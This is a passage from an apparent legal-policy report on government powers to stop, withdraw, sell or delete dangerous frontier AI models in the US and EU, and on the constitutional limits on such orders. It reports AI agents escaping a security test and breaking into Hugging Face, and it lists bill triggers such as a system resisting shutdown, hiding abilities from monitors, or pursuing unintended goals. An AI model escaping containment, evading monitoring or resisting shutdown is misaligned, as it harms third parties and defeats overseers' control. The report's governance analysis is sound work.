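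A more basic problem is whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could argue that foreign users might copy much of the model's ability through distillation. But distillation looks similar to reconstructing source code from compiled software, which engineers can sometimes do, and the department still exempts compiled software from the deemed export rule.

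In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote use. Model weights fit existing law much better, but an order covering only the weights would have affected few people apart from Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the fault.

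No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the export control statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government could therefore send a similar letter again, and a developer would have to comply before knowing whether the letter was lawful.

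#### The staged return

Insurance Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a key official in the negotiations with Anthropic. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the demonstrated bypass and agreed to security commitments, including looking for new weaknesses itself. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, less than three weeks after the letter.

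The repair supports part of each side's account. As Anthropic had suggested, the fault was narrow enough for one new filter to block it, but the company could perhaps have made the repair when officials first asked. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the episode might best be seen as a disputed safety intervention that used the wrong legal instrument. That seems right, because the nationality rule had little to do with the danger. An American criminal could have used the same bypass. The government apparently used export control law because it was available and fast.

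A week before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of new models. The order stated that it did not authorise a mandatory licensing system, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had now created one by precedent. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 gives this argument some support, although the delay was based on a voluntary agreement.

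The order was a fast but narrow way to control a dangerous model. Anthropic kept the weights and could continue developing the model with its American staff. The order did not make the weights harder to steal, and the Commerce Department had no power to move them to a safer holder.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least largely from abroad, but an order can then take effect immediately. The act suits a foreign-owned model better than an American one, because a domestic developer's carelessness is not a foreign threat.

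The act also has an exemption that could protect AI models. It bars the president from using the act to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Legion argued that it also protects Fable. A model's answers closely resemble informational materials, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers the weights or a program that breaks into a computer by itself.

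In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. The case concerned tariffs, so the president can still use the act to block foreign transactions. But the ruling showed that a majority of the justices would not read the act's broad wording as permission for whatever a president considers useful in an emergency. A president who used the act to shut down an American company's model would be relying on a similarly generous reading.

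The act allows the president to confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in them. It does not allow the president to force an American developer to sell its model to another American company.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other orders when national defence requires it. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

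The Defense Production Act is mainly useful for increasing the supply of something. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon eventually blacklisted the company under other laws. If the threat had succeeded, the military would have gained access to the model and Anthropic would have kept it, which is closer to a compulsory licence than to a sale.

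A president might try to use the allocation power indirectly, by directing data centres to reserve their chips for defence work so that a developer had too few to run its model. The government would have to show that the chips were needed for national defence, and a court might well reject this as a pretext. The original act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

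The government can also use the Defense Production Act to get information from companies. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used it to require developers to report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Charitable assets and OpenAI

State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity's managers use its assets for the wrong purpose. A judge can stop a transaction, replace the managers or move the assets to another charity. This power matters for AI because OpenAI began as a non-profit whose purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

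When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. OpenAI accepted conditions, and in October 2025 the attorneys general announced that they would not oppose the plan. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the new company's shares and kept the right to appoint its directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

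The attorneys general could have treated danger as a reason to act, because a reckless release might conflict with the charity's purpose, but they settled for conduct remedies. The restructuring would also make it harder to transfer a model, because the weights now belong to a business in which other investors own most of the shares. The charity holds a block of shares and the right to appoint directors. A court could move both to a different charity, which would change who controlled OpenAI but leave the model with the business.

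Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, tried to reverse the restructuring through a private lawsuit. He argued that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose, and he also asked the court to remove its leaders. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The case left open whether a court would undo such a restructuring if someone challenged it in time. A lawsuit of this kind would be of little use against most other developers, since they have never been charities.

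### The EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the AI Act is the closest thing to a general power to withdraw a dangerous model. It allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. General-purpose models are those that can perform many different tasks, and they include every frontier model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

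The Commission could probably have a model withdrawn solely because it is dangerous. The article lets the Commission act where it is "necessary and appropriate", and does not require the provider to have broken another rule. In practice the Commission would probably want the model evaluated first, and might discuss less drastic measures with the provider. The act sets no deadline for these steps, so it is hard to predict whether a withdrawal would take days or months.

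Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable. The code lists loss of control among those risks, but each developer judges for itself whether its own model's risks are unacceptable.

National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, the products built from models. They can require the company responsible for a high-risk system to remove a danger to health or safety, even if the system follows all the rules. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes AI used in hiring and policing, and a frontier model does not qualify merely because it is powerful. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

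A withdrawal under Article 93 applies to the EU market. An American developer could keep the weights, continue selling the model elsewhere and use it internally to build the next one. The withdrawal would only partly protect Europeans from misuse, because an attacker in another country could still use the model against them.

### Which powers allow a stop or a transfer

| Power | What triggers it | What it can order | Who decides | Speed | Is danger alone enough? |
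|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US monopoly law | An illegal monopoly | A breakup, a sale or conduct rules | A judge | Years | No |
| US merger law | A purchase that may reduce competition | Blocking or undoing the purchase | Usually a judge | Months to years | No |
| FTC Act (consumer protection) | Deception or likely injury to consumers | A ban on the practice; deletion | The FTC or a judge | Days for a temporary order; otherwise up to years | Possibly |
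| Export controls | A threat to national security | Licences for exports | The Commerce Department | Hours | Yes, but only for foreign access |
| Emergency economic powers | An emergency with a foreign source | Blocking foreign transactions | The president | Hours | No |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Priority for government orders | The president | Days | No |
| Charity law | Misuse of charitable assets | New managers; return or transfer of assets | A judge, at an attorney general's request | Months to years | Only if it conflicts with the charity's purpose |
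| EU competition law | Abuse of a dominant position | Conduct or structural remedies | The European Commission | Years | No |
| Digital Markets Act | Repeated violations by a gatekeeper | Conduct or structural remedies | The European Commission | Years | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk from a general-purpose model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The European Commission | No deadline | Probably |

Export controls and the AI Act can stop a developer from offering a dangerous model, and the FTC might persuade a judge to do so, but these powers do not include ordering a sale. Competition law allows a forced sale, but only to remedy a competition violation. The national security power that the US government used against Grindr and TikTok also allows one, but only when the owner is foreign.

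A regulator could try to combine these laws, for example by suspending a model under one while pursuing a sale under another. This would only work if the developer also had an illegal monopoly, had a foreign owner or had misused charitable assets. Otherwise the regulator could keep the model off the market for a time but could not legally force its sale. A developer might still sell voluntarily to end a long suspension, as companies do when CFIUS objects to their ownership.

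### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government explicit power to shut down AI systems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from answering anyone, and shut it down completely.

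The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident", which means any of these events outside structured testing:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
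- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to check this, for instance by inspecting the site. Keeping the weights makes sense if investigators need to find out what went wrong, but the model would still exist after the shutdown and somebody would have to guard it.

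A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order, and defying the order could cost $20 million a day. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no test for when the model may return, although this took the most negotiation in the June episode.

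Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes red-teaming, a form of testing that imitates an attack, but that exclusion may not apply because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. However, the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. Congress could remove the doubt by covering anything a system does after it escapes from a test.

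The bill would not let the government act before an incident, but the rival FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could also stop the model's training and the developer's own use of it. A first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each. Neither bill would let the government transfer a model to a new owner.

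In late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but Democrats will then control the House and he will be part of their leadership.

### How often harmful AI systems get stopped

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty instruments written specifically to govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Of these binding provisions, only Article 93 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models.

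Of the other binding provisions, Vietnam's law comes closest to a complete system, because developers must respond to a serious incident and the authorities can order a suspension or recall. Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to protect lives. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency because no single agency is responsible. China's measures mostly concern illegal content and let regulators suspend a service that refuses to correct it.

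Perez did not try to cover every country, and he left out general laws such as vehicle codes. His count therefore understates what governments can do, since it excludes general powers such as export controls. It is better evidence that legislators writing AI laws have rarely thought about who may stop a system and when it may restart.

He contrasts this with aviation. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. The aircraft could fly again only after Boeing had changed the software and each plane had received specified repairs. The regulator did not have to take the aircraft away from the airlines, partly because a grounded plane is easy to see, unlike a model running on a private server.

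Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often harmful systems are stopped in practice. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents from 2003 to 2026 by what stopped each system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. He then resolved their disagreements under rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole collection, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only a minor part.

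In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Where something did, it was usually a decision by an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company or another private organisation | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Perez also asked why nobody had stopped the system in 972 of the incidents. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it but didn't. Of the other 632, he classified 506 as lacking the legal or institutional authority to stop the system and 126 as lacking the technology.

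Perez's result depends heavily on how he classified certain harms. The coding rules treated deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, although reliable screening for such content does not exist either. The two language models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents, and Perez has no figure for how often they agreed on whether the gap was legal or technical. He rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The database also contains few successful stops, because people rarely report harms that somebody quietly prevented.

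The small group of incidents involving systems that acted with little human supervision is more relevant to dangerous frontier models than the overall figures. In this group, the gap was technical in 30 incidents and legal in five. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and six involved software agents. Six incidents are too few to support a general conclusion, but they give no reason to think that new legal powers alone would be enough.

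The Hugging Face break-in happened after Perez had collected his data. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI needed another four days to trace them to its own agents. Until then, a government official with the authority to order a shutdown would not have known which company to give the order to.

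## Constitutional limits on seizing, selling or destroying a model

If Congress let an agency order a developer to delete, sell or temporarily stop running a dangerous model, the developer would sue and could raise several constitutional claims. It could seek payment for lost property, or argue that the order restricted speech, that it never got a fair hearing, that Congress had singled it out for punishment, or that officials were retaliating against a critic. No court has yet ruled on an order to sell or delete a frontier model. The nearest precedents are older cases about pesticides, raisins and encryption, the TikTok litigation, and two 2026 rulings on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

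### Property and compensation

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Closed weights are probably property because they are trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use its research when assessing competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets and that their value depends on keeping them from others. A developer that has published its weights has no secret left, so its claim would be much weaker.

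Monsanto won only in part. It could seek payment for data it submitted from 1972 to 1978, because the law guaranteed confidentiality in those years. After 1978 the law specified in advance how the agency would use companies' data, so a company that applied anyway had accepted the terms. Congress could try the same approach with AI by allowing new releases only if the developer agrees that the government may later withdraw the model, though this would not cover models already on the market.

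*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits how far the government can push this kind of bargain. A federal programme meant to stabilise prices made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, as seizing land would be, and that permission to sell raisins was not a special favour the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished the Monsanto case by writing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." The government would compare a frontier model to a pesticide, and the developer would reply that most people use it for ordinary tasks such as writing emails and code.

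#### Deletion

Deletion differs from the raisin programme because nobody receives the property. The government's best argument is the old rule that it owes no compensation for removing a public hazard, or "abating a nuisance". In 1887 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a Kansas brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. In 1928 it let Virginia cut down ornamental cedars that carried a fungus deadly to nearby apple orchards, without paying for the trees. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation over Maryland's ban on rapid-fire gun triggers, partly because owners did not have to give the devices to the state or anyone else.

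The developer could reasonably reply that the comparison with diseased trees is weaker if the danger comes from a few uses that a filter could block. The developer could also cite a 1992 Supreme Court decision, which held that a state cannot avoid paying a landowner merely by declaring a use harmful if the new rule makes the land worthless and older law would have allowed the use. But the Court warned owners of commercial goods in the same opinion that new rules might make those goods worthless, and weights resemble goods more than land.

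*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) suggests that the government would not have to pay compensation for a milder order. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, including those people had acquired legally before the ban, because owners could still keep them, give them away or charge admission to see them. By the same reasoning, the government could probably ban a developer from selling access to a model without owing the developer compensation, as long as the developer could keep the weights and use them internally. A short suspension is even less likely to require compensation. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

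#### Forced sale

TikTok argued that the 2024 law requiring ByteDance to sell it or face a ban was a taking. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the claim. A rule is automatically a taking if it makes an owner accept a physical invasion of the property or removes all economically beneficial use. TikTok relied on the second ground, but it could still sell its business. Even without the recommendation algorithm, it had a codebase, a brand and a large user base to sell. The main obstacle to a sale was China's export ban.

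An American developer would find it hard to distinguish its case, since it would receive whatever the buyer paid. Its main complaint would be that the price was low, because few companies could run the model and all of them would know about the deadline. If the government chose the buyer and set the price, the order would look much more like the raisin programme.

The court's reasoning could also help the government defend a deletion order. A developer that deletes one model still has its code, data, staff and other models, so it has not lost everything. The result depends on whether a judge considers the model alone or the whole business. If the loss is partial, judges weigh its size, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and owners usually lose.

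#### The possible bill

The government could owe enormous compensation for taking a leading model. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). One model is worth far less than the company, since it will soon be out of date and the company can train another. But if a court attributed even a tenth of that value to the model, the government would owe about $175 billion, more than twelve times what the TikTok joint venture cost. The government probably couldn't declare the model too dangerous to use and then pay almost nothing for it, because courts generally ignore a fall in value that the taking itself causes.

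A takings claim rarely blocks an order. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but the Supreme Court said in the Monsanto case that owners can't stop a taking authorised by law if they can sue for compensation afterwards. The prospect of paying huge compensation may do more to discourage Congress from passing such a law than to stop an agency from using it.

### Are weights or outputs speech?

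In the 1990s, American courts began treating some software as speech protected by the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expression and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor's challenge to the same rules, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may still regulate what a program does, given a good enough reason.

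Weights don't fit these cases well. Programmers can read source code to learn how it works, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way. The judges in Bernstein's case also limited their ruling to source code and did not decide whether the compiled version that a machine runs is protected. This supports Mark and Scher's view that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. A developer could still argue that it shapes a model's values through training, much as an editor shapes a magazine. The Supreme Court has recognised editorial choices about other people's posts as speech, but has not decided whether choices made by a machine also count.

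Outputs look more like speech, and courts have so far treated them inconsistently. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway in Florida let a lawsuit against Character.AI proceed, brought by a mother whose teenage son killed himself after becoming attached to one of the company's chatbots. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, although she allowed the company to rely on its users' free speech rights. The same month, a Georgia judge rejected a libel claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement, applying the constitutional limits on libel much as a court would for a newspaper. Neither ruling binds other courts.

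The developer may not need to settle whether a model speaks, because the model's users speak and also have a right to receive information. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an effective ban on a platform with 170 million American users would burden their expression.

#### The test from the TikTok case

In January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law, though it noted that it had never treated a rule about who controls a company as a direct restriction on expression. It then had to choose how strictly to review the law. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its subject, and the government must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling goal. Other laws that restrict speech usually face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important goal unrelated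 to suppressing speech and forbids restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the TikTok divestiture law because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting users' data, regardless of what users said in their videos. The Court upheld the law, deferring to the government's prediction that China might use TikTok to get the data, even if it had not yet done so.

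The level of scrutiny for a law against dangerous models would depend on how Congress described the danger. A law against models that break into computers by themselves targets an action, so intermediate scrutiny would probably apply. A law against models that explain how to make a pathogen targets information, which makes strict scrutiny more likely. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law against models that produce disfavored political views.

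The government's best strategy would be to justify the law by citing harmful actions and show that Congress would have passed it for that reason alone. This worked in the TikTok case. The government also feared that China would manipulate what Americans watched, which arguably concerned content, but the justices decided that Congress would have passed the law because of the data collection risk alone.

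The Supreme Court described the TikTok law as a "conditional ban", which a sale would lift. A deletion order would have no such condition, so the government would have to explain why putting the weights in secure storage or adding a filter was not enough.

The D.C. Circuit preferred divestiture to ByteDance's rejected proposal for a security agreement, which would have let the government temporarily stop the platform. The court thought that involving officials in the daily operation of a major communications platform would raise new First Amendment questions. Halting a model until officials approved its answers would raise the same concern.

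An American developer could also argue that the TikTok precedent doesn't apply to it. The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their decision and relied on China's ability to control the company. In the appeals court, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan traced restrictions on foreign control of radio to 1912. The government could make little use of that history against a domestic company.

### Notice, evidence and a hearing

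The Fifth Amendment also requires "due process of law" before the government deprives anyone of property. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a CFIUS review in which the company saw none of the evidence. Two years later the appeals court in Washington ruled that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. The court allowed the government to keep the classified evidence secret and did not cancel the order to sell.

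The same court applied similar principles in August 2026 to Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the rule from the Hesai case. Unless the government shows a particular need for urgent action, it must notify an organisation before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified material and let the organisation reply at least in writing. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which gave no details of the security concern, would be open to challenge under this rule.

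The government's best argument for acting without notice is that a warning could defeat the order. Courts let officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without notice because the group could move it if warned. A developer could copy a model's weights to a hidden drive even faster.

That argument justifies freezing a model without warning, but not deleting it without a hearing. Once officials have stopped the service and secured the known copies, they have time to show the developer their evidence. Judges decide how much procedure is due by weighing the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden of extra safeguards. A mistaken deletion might be impossible to undo, so a short delay would usually be worth it.

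The use of secret evidence could be a harder problem. The government filed classified material in the TikTok case, but both courts relied only on the public record. Judges might have much less public evidence in a case about a model's ability to attack military systems.

### Laws aimed at one company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person without a trial. TikTok argued that the 2024 law was a bill of attainder because it named the company. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the law singled out TikTok but held that it was not a punishment. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the ban on attainder protects corporations.

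The judges applied three tests to decide whether the TikTok divestiture law was a punishment. The first was whether the law resembles punishments that legislatures imposed in the past, such as confiscating property or barring someone from a profession. The judges compared it instead to an ordinary limit on what businesses a company may own, because TikTok's owner could sell the business and TikTok could return to the American market any time after a sale. The second was whether the burden is so disproportionate that the law can't have a genuine purpose other than punishment. The law passed this test because removing a security risk is a conventional aim. The third required unmistakable evidence that Congress meant to punish, which TikTok did not have.

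TikTok also complained of unequal treatment. The judges answered that Congress may single out a company for an appropriate reason, such as a risk specific to that company.

A law ordering a named developer to delete its model would be easier to challenge in court than one ordering a sale, because deletion more closely resembles confiscation and the developer could do nothing to get the model back. The government would still have a good argument that it was removing a danger. Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting general criteria, such as a demonstrated ability to attack critical infrastructure, and letting an agency decide which models meet them.

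The rulings on takings and attainder come from one appeals court. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* explains that the Supreme Court told the parties to focus on the First Amendment, so the justices did not review those rulings.

### Seizure without a statute

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is a precedent against a president seizing a model without a law authorizing it. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do it.

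Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Truman's seizure failed partly because Congress had considered giving presidents this power in labour disputes and decided against it.

The government's best argument would be that Congress has never dealt with a model that might cause a catastrophe within hours, so the president has some room to act. That argument might justify a very short emergency measure, but it would be much weaker for a permanent seizure, because Congress has let the president's old requisition power lapse and tightly limited confiscation under the emergency powers act. Perez points out that Congress also hasn't passed a general law deciding who may stop an AI system.

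### Retaliation and the Anthropic rulings

Officials can use a valid law unconstitutionally if their real reason is to punish criticism. Anthropic made this argument after it refused to lift its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Challenges to a designation under one of those laws go directly to the appeals court in Washington, so two courts examined largely the same events.

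Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, concluding that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. Anthropic had applied the same restrictions for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a security clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. The government threatened the company only after the dispute became public, and punished it a day after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his refusal. A Pentagon memo said that the risk had grown because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

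On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026) reproduces the court's discussion of free speech. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the Pentagon had harmed the company, but it found no link between the two. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, the majority reasoned, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term allowing all lawful uses.

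Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing. The government told her it still feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, so it is hard to believe that accepting the term would have removed the supposed risk. But the measures she reviewed were also much broader than the decision before the appeals court. Hegseth's announcement, read literally, barred a company that sold boots to the army from buying a Claude subscription. The appeals court's case concerned only what the Pentagon and its suppliers could use in military work.

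The courts also disagreed about how closely to check the government's technical claims. The Pentagon's four-page memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Judge Lin thought the lack of advance notice violated due process because it denied Anthropic the chance to correct this mistake.

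Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using models that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterward. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to address deliberate sabotage, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

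The ruling helps the government less than it first appears, because the Pentagon was acting as a customer. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment did not oblige the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous. An agency that orders a developer to delete a model is regulating it, and courts allow the government less freedom in that role. The agency could strengthen its case by testing competitors' models in the same way and recording the danger before any public quarrel begins.

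Both cases may continue for years. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

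Whether a court suspends an order during the case matters as much as the final ruling. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during a war. A developer seeking to suspend a temporary halt could meet the same response. A judge would have more reason to suspend a deletion order, since the developer might have nothing left to recover by the time it won.

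### Property and proportionality in the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to own and use lawfully acquired property. The EU and its member states may deprive someone of property only in the public interest, under a law, and with fair compensation paid in good time. They may regulate how people use property if the general interest requires it.

Any such measure must also be proportionate. Judges ask whether it can achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit.

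The closest precedent to a deletion order is a 2003 ruling on fish farms by the EU's Court of Justice. Following EU rules on animal disease, British authorities had made farms in Scotland destroy or slaughter their stock after outbreaks. The court held that the owners had no right to compensation because the measures were urgent, protected other farms, and let the owners restock and carry on their business. An AI developer that deletes a model can also train a replacement, so the EU might not have to pay compensation for a deletion in a real emergency. The developer would reply that disease destroys the value of the fish, while a dangerous model can still be very valuable.

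The government would probably find it harder to show that its action is proportionate than to pay compensation. If a future law let the European Commission order a model's weights deleted or sold, the Commission would have to explain why withdrawing the model under the AI Act or storing the weights securely would not be enough. A temporary suspension would be much easier to defend.

EU law resembles American law on urgent action without notice. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice accepted that authorities may freeze a terrorism suspect's assets without warning. But it annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi because nobody had given him the evidence against him afterwards.

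### Which objections are most likely to succeed

The table ranks the American objections to each type of order, with 1 as the most likely to defeat it. The ranking is a judgement and assumes that a statute clearly authorises the order. Without such a statute, the *Youngstown* objection would rank first in every column and would probably defeat an order to sell or delete a model.

| Objection | Deletion order | Forced sale | Temporary halt |
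|---|---|---|---|
| No fair hearing | 1. Likely to succeed if officials delete first | 1. Likely to succeed if they withhold unclassified evidence | 3. A prompt hearing afterwards may be enough |
| Restriction of speech | 2. Possible, because a milder measure might work | 3. Unlikely if the law targets harmful actions | 2. Possible if the halt has no time limit |
| Retaliation | 3. Depends on evidence of motive | 2. Depends on evidence of motive | 1. Depends on evidence of motive; quick decisions may leave little technical evidence |
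| Bill of attainder | 4. Possible if Congress names the company | 5. Very unlikely after the TikTok ruling | 4. Very unlikely |
| Taking without payment | 5. Could cost billions but would rarely block the order | 4. The buyer's payment answers most of it | 5. Very unlikely if the halt is short |

The hearing objection ranks highly because officials in a hurry are likely to skip steps, but it is also the easiest to fix. An agency that loses on this ground can disclose its evidence, listen to the developer and issue the order again. But if a court finds that the order violated free speech or was retaliatory, the agency may have no lawful way to reissue it.

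## Splitting an AI developer into separate companies

A breakup would probably face fewer constitutional objections than a deletion order, because shareholders could receive shares in each successor company. But a court would have to decide where to divide the business. It could separate a developer from the companies that supply its chips and computing power, divide the developer by product, or separate the researchers who train its models from the business that sells those models.

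### Separating developers from cloud and chip companies

The AI Now Institute wants to stop any one company from owning several stages of the AI supply chain. It suggests barring cloud companies from the market for models, barring model developers from related AI markets, and making the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses. It would apply the same principle to electricity, for example by stopping technology companies from owning power companies.

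The rule's effect would vary a lot between developers. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres and trains Gemini, so a court would have to break up the company. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so the rule might only force Google and Amazon to sell their shares in Anthropic.

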